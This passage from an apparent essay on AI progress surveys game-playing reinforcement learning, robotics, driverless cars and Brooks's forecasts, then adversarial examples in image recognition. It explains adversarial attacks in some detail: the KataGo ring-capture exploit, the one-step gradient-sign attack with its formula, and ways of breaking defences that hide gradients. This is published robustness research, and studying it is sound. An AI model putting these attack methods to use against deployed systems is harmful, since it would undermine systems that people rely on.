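Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which removed most of AlphaGo Zero's Go-specific features. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position means the same when rotated or reflected, which is false in chess, and had assumed that every game has a winner. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, allowed for draws, and had almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go.

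AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion chess program with evaluation rules that experts had refined by hand. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 games, drew two and lost eight. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40. Chess players objected that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match, with 155 wins and six losses, in results that DeepMind published in 2018.

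AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have searched far more selectively. But although Silver and colleagues used the same learning method for Go and chess, they trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so nothing a network learned in one game carried over to another.

### OpenAI Five

Board games are short, and both players see the whole board. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that makes about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. It chooses each time from at least 8,000 actions and sees only the parts of the map near its own team.

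OpenAI Five's network chose actions directly, without searching ahead, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm made the successful ones more likely. Like the Go programs, it trained mostly against its current self, with 20% of its games against older versions. In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of simulated play, it lost to professionals at The International, the game's main tournament. By April 2019 it had played for about 45,000 years, while a person who played eight hours a day for ten years would accumulate a little over three. That month it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0.

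OpenAI's team had expected to need new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an agent sets goals for another. According to OpenAI (2019), the fundamental improvement they needed was scale. The main difference between the version that lost and the version that won was that the winning version was trained with eight times as much compute.

The match used a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules determined what the heroes bought. The program received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers, whereas a person has to look at a screen and click for details. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, only slightly faster than the typical human time of 250. Its developers also used their knowledge of Dota to choose additional rewards for things like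 collecting resources.

The limit on heroes partly reflected the difficulty of training with more of them. Training slowed very little when OpenAI went from five heroes to 18, but when it tried 25, the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players on the new heroes before the team ran out of time. Nobody knows how much more training the full set would have required.

After the match, OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though Berner and colleagues counted as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned. Without those, it still won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

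### AlphaStar

StarCraft II combines hidden information with control of an economy and hundreds of units. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in matches announced in January 2019, then lost a live rematch. Critics complained that the winning version could see every visible part of the map at once and act in superhumanly fast bursts. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that had to move a camera around the map and keep its rate of actions within limits that a professional player approved. Raising those limits in a later experiment made the program slightly worse, so fast clicking does not explain its strength.

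AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of agents. Ordinary self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies without improving, because strategy A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. The league therefore included exploiters, agents that trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to defend themselves. DeepMind reported that each agent in an earlier version, from January 2019, experienced up to 200 years of play.

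The final agents played anonymously on the game's public server and ranked above 99.8% of players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presented this as the first time an AI had reached the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. The result was weaker than OpenAI Five's in one respect, since OpenAI Five had beaten world champions and not just top-league players. Because the opponents didn't know who they were facing, Vinyals and colleagues could not measure whether people would learn to exploit the agents over repeated games.

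AlphaStar is also the clearest exception to the idea that each new system needed less human knowledge. In a simplified version of the training, an agent with no human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game. An agent that only imitated people reached 936, and one that combined human data with reinforcement learning in several ways reached 1,540. A new strategy in StarCraft may require thousands of correct actions before it brings any benefit, and an agent exploring at random will almost never produce them.

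### MuZero learns its own simulator

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which adapts AlphaZero's search to work without the game's rules. One learned function turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and the expected reward. A third gives move probabilities and an estimate of the result, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero searches through these hidden states, whereas AlphaZero searched through exact board positions.

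During training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead along games it has already played and compares its predictions with the moves its search preferred, the rewards and the results. Its hidden state only has to contain whatever helps with those predictions, so it doesn't have to represent the board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, its learned simulator was accurate enough for ten seconds of search per move to improve its play, though it had trained with about a tenth of a second. The same method set a new record on Atari, but longer searches helped much less there, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest was because the learned model was less accurate. The method did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker, and its model allowed only one outcome for each move in a given position.

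| System | Practice | Best result | Main aids and restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Human games, then self-play | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | Human games, exact rules in the search |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 4.9 million games; 29 million for the larger version | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | Exact rules, symmetry of the board |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | Beat champion programs in chess and shogi | Exact rules, separate training for each game |
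| OpenAI Five, 2019 | About 45,000 years | 2–0 against the world champions | 17 heroes, scripted purchases, hand-designed reward |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 44 days in a league | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Human replays, limits on actions |
| MuZero, 2019 | 20 billion frames for each Atari game; number of board games not reported | Matched or exceeded AlphaZero | Simulated games for practice, separate training for each game |

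### Narrow systems or a general recipe

Sceptics, Kurenkov among them, saw these programs as narrow, because most work lacks a game's exact rules, clear winner and fast simulator.

Others saw a single general method that needed less and less human knowledge. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described the long-standing ambition as superhuman performance in the most challenging domains with no human input. AlphaZero then seemed to confirm that the method worked beyond Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, although its generality was limited to three board games.

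A robot or an office assistant would not have exact rules to work from, but by the end of 2019 this was a much weaker reason to think that game-playing methods could not spread to such uses. Before then, it was reasonable to argue that AlphaZero's success depended on exact rules. In 2019, however, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar reached a professional level without searching, and MuZero searched with a model it had learned.

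The evidence on whether game-playing systems needed human knowledge is mixed. DeepMind stopped training its Go systems on human games, then removed the features specific to Go, and finally removed the rules from the search. But when researchers moved to more complicated video games, they used human knowledge again, through hand-designed rewards in Dota and recorded human games in StarCraft. The trend towards less human input held for board games and Atari, and extending it to ordinary work in 2019 would have been a mistake.

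The sceptics were right throughout that these programs needed far more practice than people do. Even AlphaGo Zero's shorter run used about 100 times as many games as Lee Sedol had probably played in his life, and its longer run used nearly 600 times as many. OpenAI Five needed far more. None of the programs learned mainly from the real world, and a computer could score the result in every case. OpenAI acknowledged that so much experience could be impractical outside a simulation.

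Still, OpenAI Five should have shortened some people's timelines. A forecaster in 2018 might have listed long-range planning among the breakthroughs that AGI still required, and assumed it would need a new kind of algorithm. Berner and colleagues found that an existing algorithm could learn to pursue rewards six to twelve minutes, or thousands of decisions, into the future. That is far shorter than a year-long project, but it showed that an idea thought to be missing might be unnecessary. For a forecaster who expected several breakthroughs in a row, removing one considerably raises the probability of AGI in the near term.

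### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Neither side knew at the time how fragile the Go programs were. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first released in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program that trains much like AlphaZero and is far stronger than any person in normal play. They trained an attacking program only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it learned to beat this particular opponent without needing to become good at Go.

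The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it. Training a new attacker against the protected version produced a more serious exploit. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

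This attacker, trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Amateurs can beat the attacker, though. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned its strategy by studying its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Others have used the same strategy against several other Go programs.

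KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions like these. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested several stronger defences:

- A year of training on such positions did not remove the weakness. A new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version, and another won 56% against the May 2024 version even when KataGo searched heavily.
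- The team also alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the last defender with heavy search. A separately trained attacker won 81% at a lower search setting using under 5% of the defender's training compute, but only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much.
- KataGo's network processes the board through small local patches, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. The team trained a strong program with a different design, a transformer, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games.

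The defences made attacks harder, and defending against any one known attacker was easy, but the programs did not learn the general idea behind the attacks. A person who has seen the trick can recognise it when the ring has a different shape, but the trained programs often could not. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that none of them would create. Lanctot's laser-tag agents had a similar problem with unfamiliar partners in 2017.

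These results strengthen the narrow reading. Sceptics had pointed out that a Go program could do nothing except play Go, and its skill turned out not to cover even all of Go. But the results are better evidence about reliability than about capability. KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and a system with rare, strange failures could do much valuable work wherever nobody is trying to exploit it. The discovery also came too late to justify a forecast made in 2018, though there were hints by 2019. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one Dota program, and DeepMind had added exploiters to AlphaStar's league to find such weaknesses.

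### Where the methods went after 2019

OpenAI retired OpenAI Five after its public games, and neither it nor AlphaStar became the basis of a general-purpose system. AlphaZero and MuZero had more direct successors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites work that extended MuZero to situations involving chance and used it to control video compression. EfficientZero, a version of MuZero, learned Atari games from two hours of play. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game and found new methods.

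Mathematics suited the approach because a computer can check a proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go. In 2024 DeepMind combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's style of learning in AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The language model supplied knowledge from human text, and the proof checker allowed unlimited practice with clear results. The sceptics had been right that the method needed such conditions, but valuable work beyond board games could also meet them.

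## Robots and Moravec's paradox

A real robot cannot practise at the speed of a simulated game. Between 2015 and 2019, robots were far behind game-playing systems, and the public could see the limits of AI most easily in the robots' failures.

### The paradox and its explanation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

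Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them large, efficient brain regions for these skills. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because their brains are badly suited to it. Walking feels easy to them because they are unaware of the computation it takes. This lack of awareness was also a problem for programmers in the 1980s, since nobody can write down the rules for a skill they perform unconsciously.

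The paradox predicts that machines will master algebra, chess and bookkeeping well before they can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it doesn't predict when. Moravec himself expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038. By 2015, deep learning had also made part of the predicted order doubtful. Neural networks, which learn from examples rather than hand-written rules, had made rapid progress in image recognition, one of the skills Moravec considered hard for machines. It was unclear whether they would make similar progress in movement.

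### The DARPA finals

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up a robotics contest after the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, where it was too dangerous for people to work. Twenty-three teams reached the finals in California in June 2015. As Pellerin (2015) reported in *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals*, each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks on its own battery, with a deliberately poor radio link to its operators. The tasks included driving a car, crossing rubble, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs.

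A team from the South Korean university KAIST won the $2 million first prize at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, finishing in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. The next two teams took 50:26 and 55:15, according to Crowe (2015) in *7 Things We Learned After the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. No other team completed all eight tasks. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) records that ten teams earned more than half the points and four earned none.

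A compilation video of robots falling at the DARPA Robotics Challenge drew 1.4 million views in a month. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collected the teams' own accounts of what had gone wrong. Most of the humanoid robots fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Behaviours that had worked perfectly in the laboratory failed after tiny changes. One robot fell because it misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres, and the winning team had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. No robot held the stair rail or put a hand on a wall to steady itself.

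But people caused many of the failures. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. The contest convinced Atkeson and colleagues that the problem was the operators rather than the robots, as they had previously believed.

Marc Raibert, whose company Boston Dynamics had built several of the robots, told MIT Technology Review that the event let everyone see "how hard robotics really is" (*Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge*). Others replied that the robots had improved enormously since the December 2013 trials, when they hung from safety tethers and relied even more on remote control. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* makes this case but concedes that robots were nowhere near doing such tasks by themselves.

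The finals were weaker evidence about deep learning than they seemed. The controller that Atkeson's team used to keep its robot upright solved explicit equations for forces and balance rather than learning from experience, and people chose what the robot did next. The falls showed how far robotics had come with such methods, but not what learning could add.

### Fourteen robots learn to grasp

Google tested learning on real robots at an unusual scale. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months and recorded over 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of a bin. People only switched the robots on and changed the objects.

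The network receives a camera image and a proposed movement of the gripper, and estimates the probability that the movement will end in a successful grasp. To choose a movement, the program samples 64 candidates, keeps the six with the highest estimates, samples 64 more that resemble those six, and repeats this once more. It chooses a new movement two to five times a second, so it can correct course if an object slips or the gripper drifts. At first the arms moved at random and succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. The team then retrained the network as the data grew and used it to choose the movements.

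In the main test, the robot had to empty a bin of objects it had never seen. It failed on 10% of its first ten attempts and 17.5% of its first 30, averaged over four runs. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed on 32.5% and 50.8%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the hand-designed system, because its camera was about a metre from the table, while many practical systems mount the camera on the wrist.

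Levine and colleagues also trained the network on smaller shares of the data. Over the first 30 attempts, it failed 47.5% of the time with an eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. The last two doublings each removed roughly 30% of the remaining failures, though the later data were of better quality.

Even if robots needed only more data, they would need far more of it. If each doubling still cut the failure rate by 30%, getting from 17.5% to 1% would take about eight more doublings, or some 200 million attempts. The same arms would need over 40 years to make that many attempts, and finishing in two months would take about 3,500 arms. The resulting robot could pick things up from a flat surface, but the team did not expect its network to cope with shelves, narrow cubbyholes, or a very different robot.

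### The Rubik's Cube hand

OpenAI avoided the need for physical practice by training in simulation. In October 2019 it presented a humanlike, five-fingered robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that the network accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

A conventional program, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces of the Rubik's Cube to turn. OpenAI said so openly, since finding the solution is easy for a computer. The network had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube, so the result was about dexterity and had little to do with solving puzzles.

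No simulator reproduces friction, worn tendons and a springy plastic cube exactly, so a network trained in only one simulation usually fails on the real hand. The team used automatic domain randomisation, which starts training in a single simulated world. As the network improves, the program varies things like the size of the cube and the strength of gravity over a wider range, so that the real world becomes one more variation. The network also has a memory, and it learned to infer from its first few moves what kind of world it was in. It kept working when the team put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of the fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe.

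To measure reliability, the team ran ten trials on the same scramble, which takes 26 quarter turns to solve, the most any position can require. Between turns, the hand often had to flip the whole cube to bring the right face to the top, so a full solution required 43 steps.

| How the system tracked the faces | Half the scramble (15 turns) | Full scramble (26 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
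| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

The 20% comes from only ten trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Even so, the figures illustrate why robots that look skilful in a video of one good run are often useless to a customer. If every step is equally risky, a 20% chance of completing 43 steps means the hand succeeds at about 96% of single steps. To finish 99% of full scrambles, it would have to succeed at 99.98% of steps.

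The robot hand was evidence for both shorter and longer timelines. A network trained only in simulation could manipulate a real cube, which many roboticists would have doubted in 2015, and its performance kept improving as the simulations became more varied. But the effort went into one task with one object, and after months of training the hand still usually dropped the cube on the hardest scramble.

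### Driverless cars

A car's only main controls are steering, power and brakes, so driving avoids most of the difficulties of hands and legs. It also attracted far more money than any other kind of robotics. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, has kept a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars, mostly from industry executives around 2017. Eighteen had target dates of 2025 or earlier. Brooks (2026) found in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of the 18 had come true, even late.

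Driverless taxis did arrive, however. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. Its rival Cruise ran one in San Francisco until a car dragged an injured pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors closed the company the following year. By September 2026 Waymo operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger.

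The cars still need people. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it contacts a remote worker, who can, for example, tell it to ignore a broken traffic light. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at unlit traffic lights that the workers could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks also describes gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

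He concludes that the industry has not delivered what it promised. That is a fair judgment of the executives of 2017, who promised cars that would need no help, but it is too strict as a measure of how much of a job machines can do. Remote workers answer occasional questions but do not drive, and a million and a half rides a month without anyone at the wheel is a large amount of automated work. The more useful lesson is that it took over a decade to get from an impressive demonstration to a dependable service, since prototypes were driving themselves on public roads by 2010. Part of the reason is that a driving error can kill someone, while mistakes in many kinds of office work do less harm.

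### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. For most, he gave a year before which the event would not happen. In the summer of 2026 he reviewed the whole list in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and graded several items early.

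| Event | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in one major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this, with remote help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo operates in 14 cities |
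| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | Not before 2026 | Not achieved, according to Brooks |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| A robot that carries packages from a van to inside the front door | Not in use before 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
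| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Very slow progress |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

In January 2026 he concluded that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had found him gloomy. The record supports him on robots in homes and hospitals.

His grading deserves some scepticism, though. A prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is correct however long after that it happens, so a forecaster who used only such dates would look good whenever progress was slow. Brooks acknowledges that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked like his 2032 item about eight years early, but he does not count it because of the remote workers. He has since relaxed that rule for the 50-city item. He also counts large language models as the advance "beyond deep learning", although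 they are deep learning on a larger scale, and he admits that he had no idea what the big advance would be. In the summer of 2026 he expected Waymo to reach about ten cities by the end of the year, and it passed that figure within weeks. Waymo would still have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove his 50-city prediction wrong.

Brooks's wrong predictions are consistent with Moravec's paradox. He judged well how quickly physical machines would develop, but did not foresee how AI would progress in language. He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over.

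### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Robots had no training data comparable to the web text that language models learn from. Vision-language-action models partly make up for this. Developers start with a network already trained on web images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces motor commands. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, output movements as strings of numbers, just as it did words. In situations absent from its robot training data, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for a predecessor without the web training.

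Success in homes that a robot has never entered is a better test than a laboratory demonstration. In September 2026 the Californian company Figure reported tests of its humanoid robots tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The company ran the test itself and chose the tasks, but the gap between the two versions suggests that recordings of people can replace much of the practice that Levine's robot arms had to do for themselves. A household robot that fails 44% of the time would still need supervision to be useful.

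Commercial plans are ahead of these results. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), executives at the Chinese company Agibot called 2026 the first year of large-scale deployment. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* (2026) suggests that humanoid robots may go into homes first.

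Brooks disagrees with nearly all of this. He expects robots in real use to remain "pathetic" in dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036, and he considers walking humanoids too dangerous to stand near. His main technical objection is that current training neglects forces and inertia and treats a robot like a character in a video game. He has sold robots of other designs for decades, so he is not a neutral judge, but that experience includes putting tens of millions of robots in homes.

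### Whether AGI has to wait for robots

Slow progress in robotics delays AGI only if the definition of AGI includes physical work or if a machine needs a body to become intelligent.

Nurses, cooks, builders and mechanics do much of the economically valuable work that AGI must match, so on a literal reading, AGI will not exist until machines can do their jobs. The surveys' definition of HLMI is even stricter, so respondents who took its wording seriously had good reason to give late dates, even if they thought machines would soon reason well.

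The opposing argument is that the consequences people worry about mostly don't depend on physical dexterity. A system that could do any job a person can do at a computer would transform the economy, and it could do AI research. It could also help develop robots, so physical work might follow a few years later. Brooks would answer that research ideas, products and mass adoption move at very different speeds, and that better software does not by itself produce better motors, skin or batteries. But AGI requires only that machines can do the work, not that they are widely adopted.

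The argument that intelligence needs a body also goes back to *Mind Children*. Moravec thought reasoning was a thin layer on top of much older knowledge of how the world behaves, and worked only because that knowledge supported it. If so, a machine that has never pushed or dropped anything would use words without understanding them, and progress in language would stall until robots caught up. Since 1991, Brooks has distinguished between robots that respond directly to their surroundings and robots that also interact with them physically through a body. He makes the narrower claim that robots working among people must do both, which is compatible with a program doing mathematics without a body.

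In 2018 the strong version of the argument, that a machine needs a body to reason, was a reasonable hypothesis with little direct evidence for or against it. People with severe paralysis from birth can reason and use language normally, so skilled movement isn't necessary for humans, but they have human brains and senses, and a machine might need something different. Later language models are better evidence against the hypothesis because they learned to write programs and solve competition mathematics from text, without a body, although people with bodies wrote that text.

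Without that strong version, Moravec's paradox undermines the argument from clumsy robots to late AGI. If movement is the hardest thing to automate, robots would have been clumsy in 2018 whether machines that could reason were ten or fifty years away. A forecaster could therefore learn almost nothing from the falls at the DARPA finals and the dropped cubes about when machines would do intellectual work. These failures did justify a low probability that machines would do nearly all work, including physical work, by 2028.

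## Adversarial examples and shortcuts in image recognition

Deep learning made much faster progress in image recognition than in robotics, and by 2017 it had nearly mastered the ImageNet challenge. That year the winning program's five best guesses missed the right category for only about 2% of photographs, down from 15.3% in 2012. Over the same years, researchers learned that they could make such programs fail on almost any photograph with changes too small for people to notice. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered in a slight way to make a model get it wrong.

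### How small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. For each image, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. Changes averaging about 0.65% of the brightness range made a network of the design that won the 2012 ImageNet contest label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich".

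The team's alterations reduced a network's accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, while random noise about 16 times as strong left half the digits correctly classified, even though people could hardly read the noisy digits. Networks with a different number of layers, or trained on entirely different images, also misclassified many of the same altered pictures.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. The simplest image classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products, and the sign of the total decides between two categories. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the weights are 2, −3 and 1. The score is

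2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8.

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.01 lowers the two pixels with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The new values are 0.49, 0.21 and 0.39, and the score falls to 0.74. The drop of 0.06 is 0.01 × (2 + 3 + 1), the permitted change multiplied by the sum of the weights without their signs. In general, if the permitted change is *ε*, the image has *n* pixel values and the average size of a weight is *m*, the attacker can move the score by

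*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *ε* *m* *n*.

No pixel changes by more than *ε*, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues used an *ε* of 0.007 for photographs, about the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. If the weights average 0.01 in size, the attacker can shift the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, lowering a panda's score from 5 to −5.5 reduces its probability from 99.3% to 0.4%. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 0.007 would typically shift the score by only about 0.03, because most of the effects would cancel.

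A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close to linear over short distances, because engineers choose nearly linear units to make training easier. An attacker can do for each pixel the calculation that training does for each weight, which gives the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value. The attack then moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases the error:

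*x′* = *x* + *ε* × sign(gradient of the error at *x*).

The attack takes one step, without a long search. On handwritten digits, which people can still read after quite large changes to the image, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, so the weakness was not limited to deep learning.

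The linear account is incomplete. The usual networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the argument assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that they don't, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction, yet the attack still works. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) shows that adding a single faint pattern can cause errors on most photographs, and that such patterns carry over from one network to another.

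### Defences that failed and one that held

The obvious defence is to train on altered images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into the method that most later work builds on. They looked for weights *θ* that minimise

the average over images of [the largest error that any change of up to *ε* can cause].

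Each training step therefore begins with an attack, in which the program takes seven small gradient steps to find a change to each image that increases the model's error. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed images.

Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of the unaltered test images correctly but would get almost none right under a strong attack. The adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested. Larger networks resisted attacks better, while small ones trained this way gave every image the same label. The researchers called the result far from satisfactory but hoped robust networks might be within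 reach.

Many other groups proposed defences that appeared to work better. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference, and found that seven appeared strong only because they kept the attacker from calculating a useful gradient. For example, a defence might clean up each image before classifying it, using a step that has no gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally to get the output but ignored it when calculating the gradient. This approximation works because the cleaned image closely resembles the original. When a defence altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

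The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Without added adversarial training, the six classified between 0% and 9% of test images correctly under attack. The method from Mądry's team, one of the two that did not depend on spoiled gradients, classified 47% correctly. A defender has to show that no attack can succeed, so the published results had made the defences look much better than they were. By the end of 2018, after five years of work, the best tested defence for small photographs still failed more than half the time under attack.

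### Texture instead of shape

Networks can classify objects differently from people even when no one is attacking them. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed each picture to people for 300 milliseconds and also tested four standard networks on the same pictures. The people and the networks had to choose among 16 categories. The table counts only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

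| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 retrained on stylised images | 81% |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This made texture useless as a clue but left shape mostly intact. A network of the same design trained on these pictures relied mainly on shape. It was also more accurate under almost every kind of distortion tested, including random noise and changes in contrast, although it had never trained on them. Training on both the repainted and the original photographs, then on the originals alone, slightly raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet as well.

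The bias therefore came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could use only separate patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of an object. Its five best guesses included the right ImageNet category 70% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Training on ImageNet encouraged networks to rely on texture because texture was usually enough to identify the category. On the stylised pictures, the patch network's score was only 10%.

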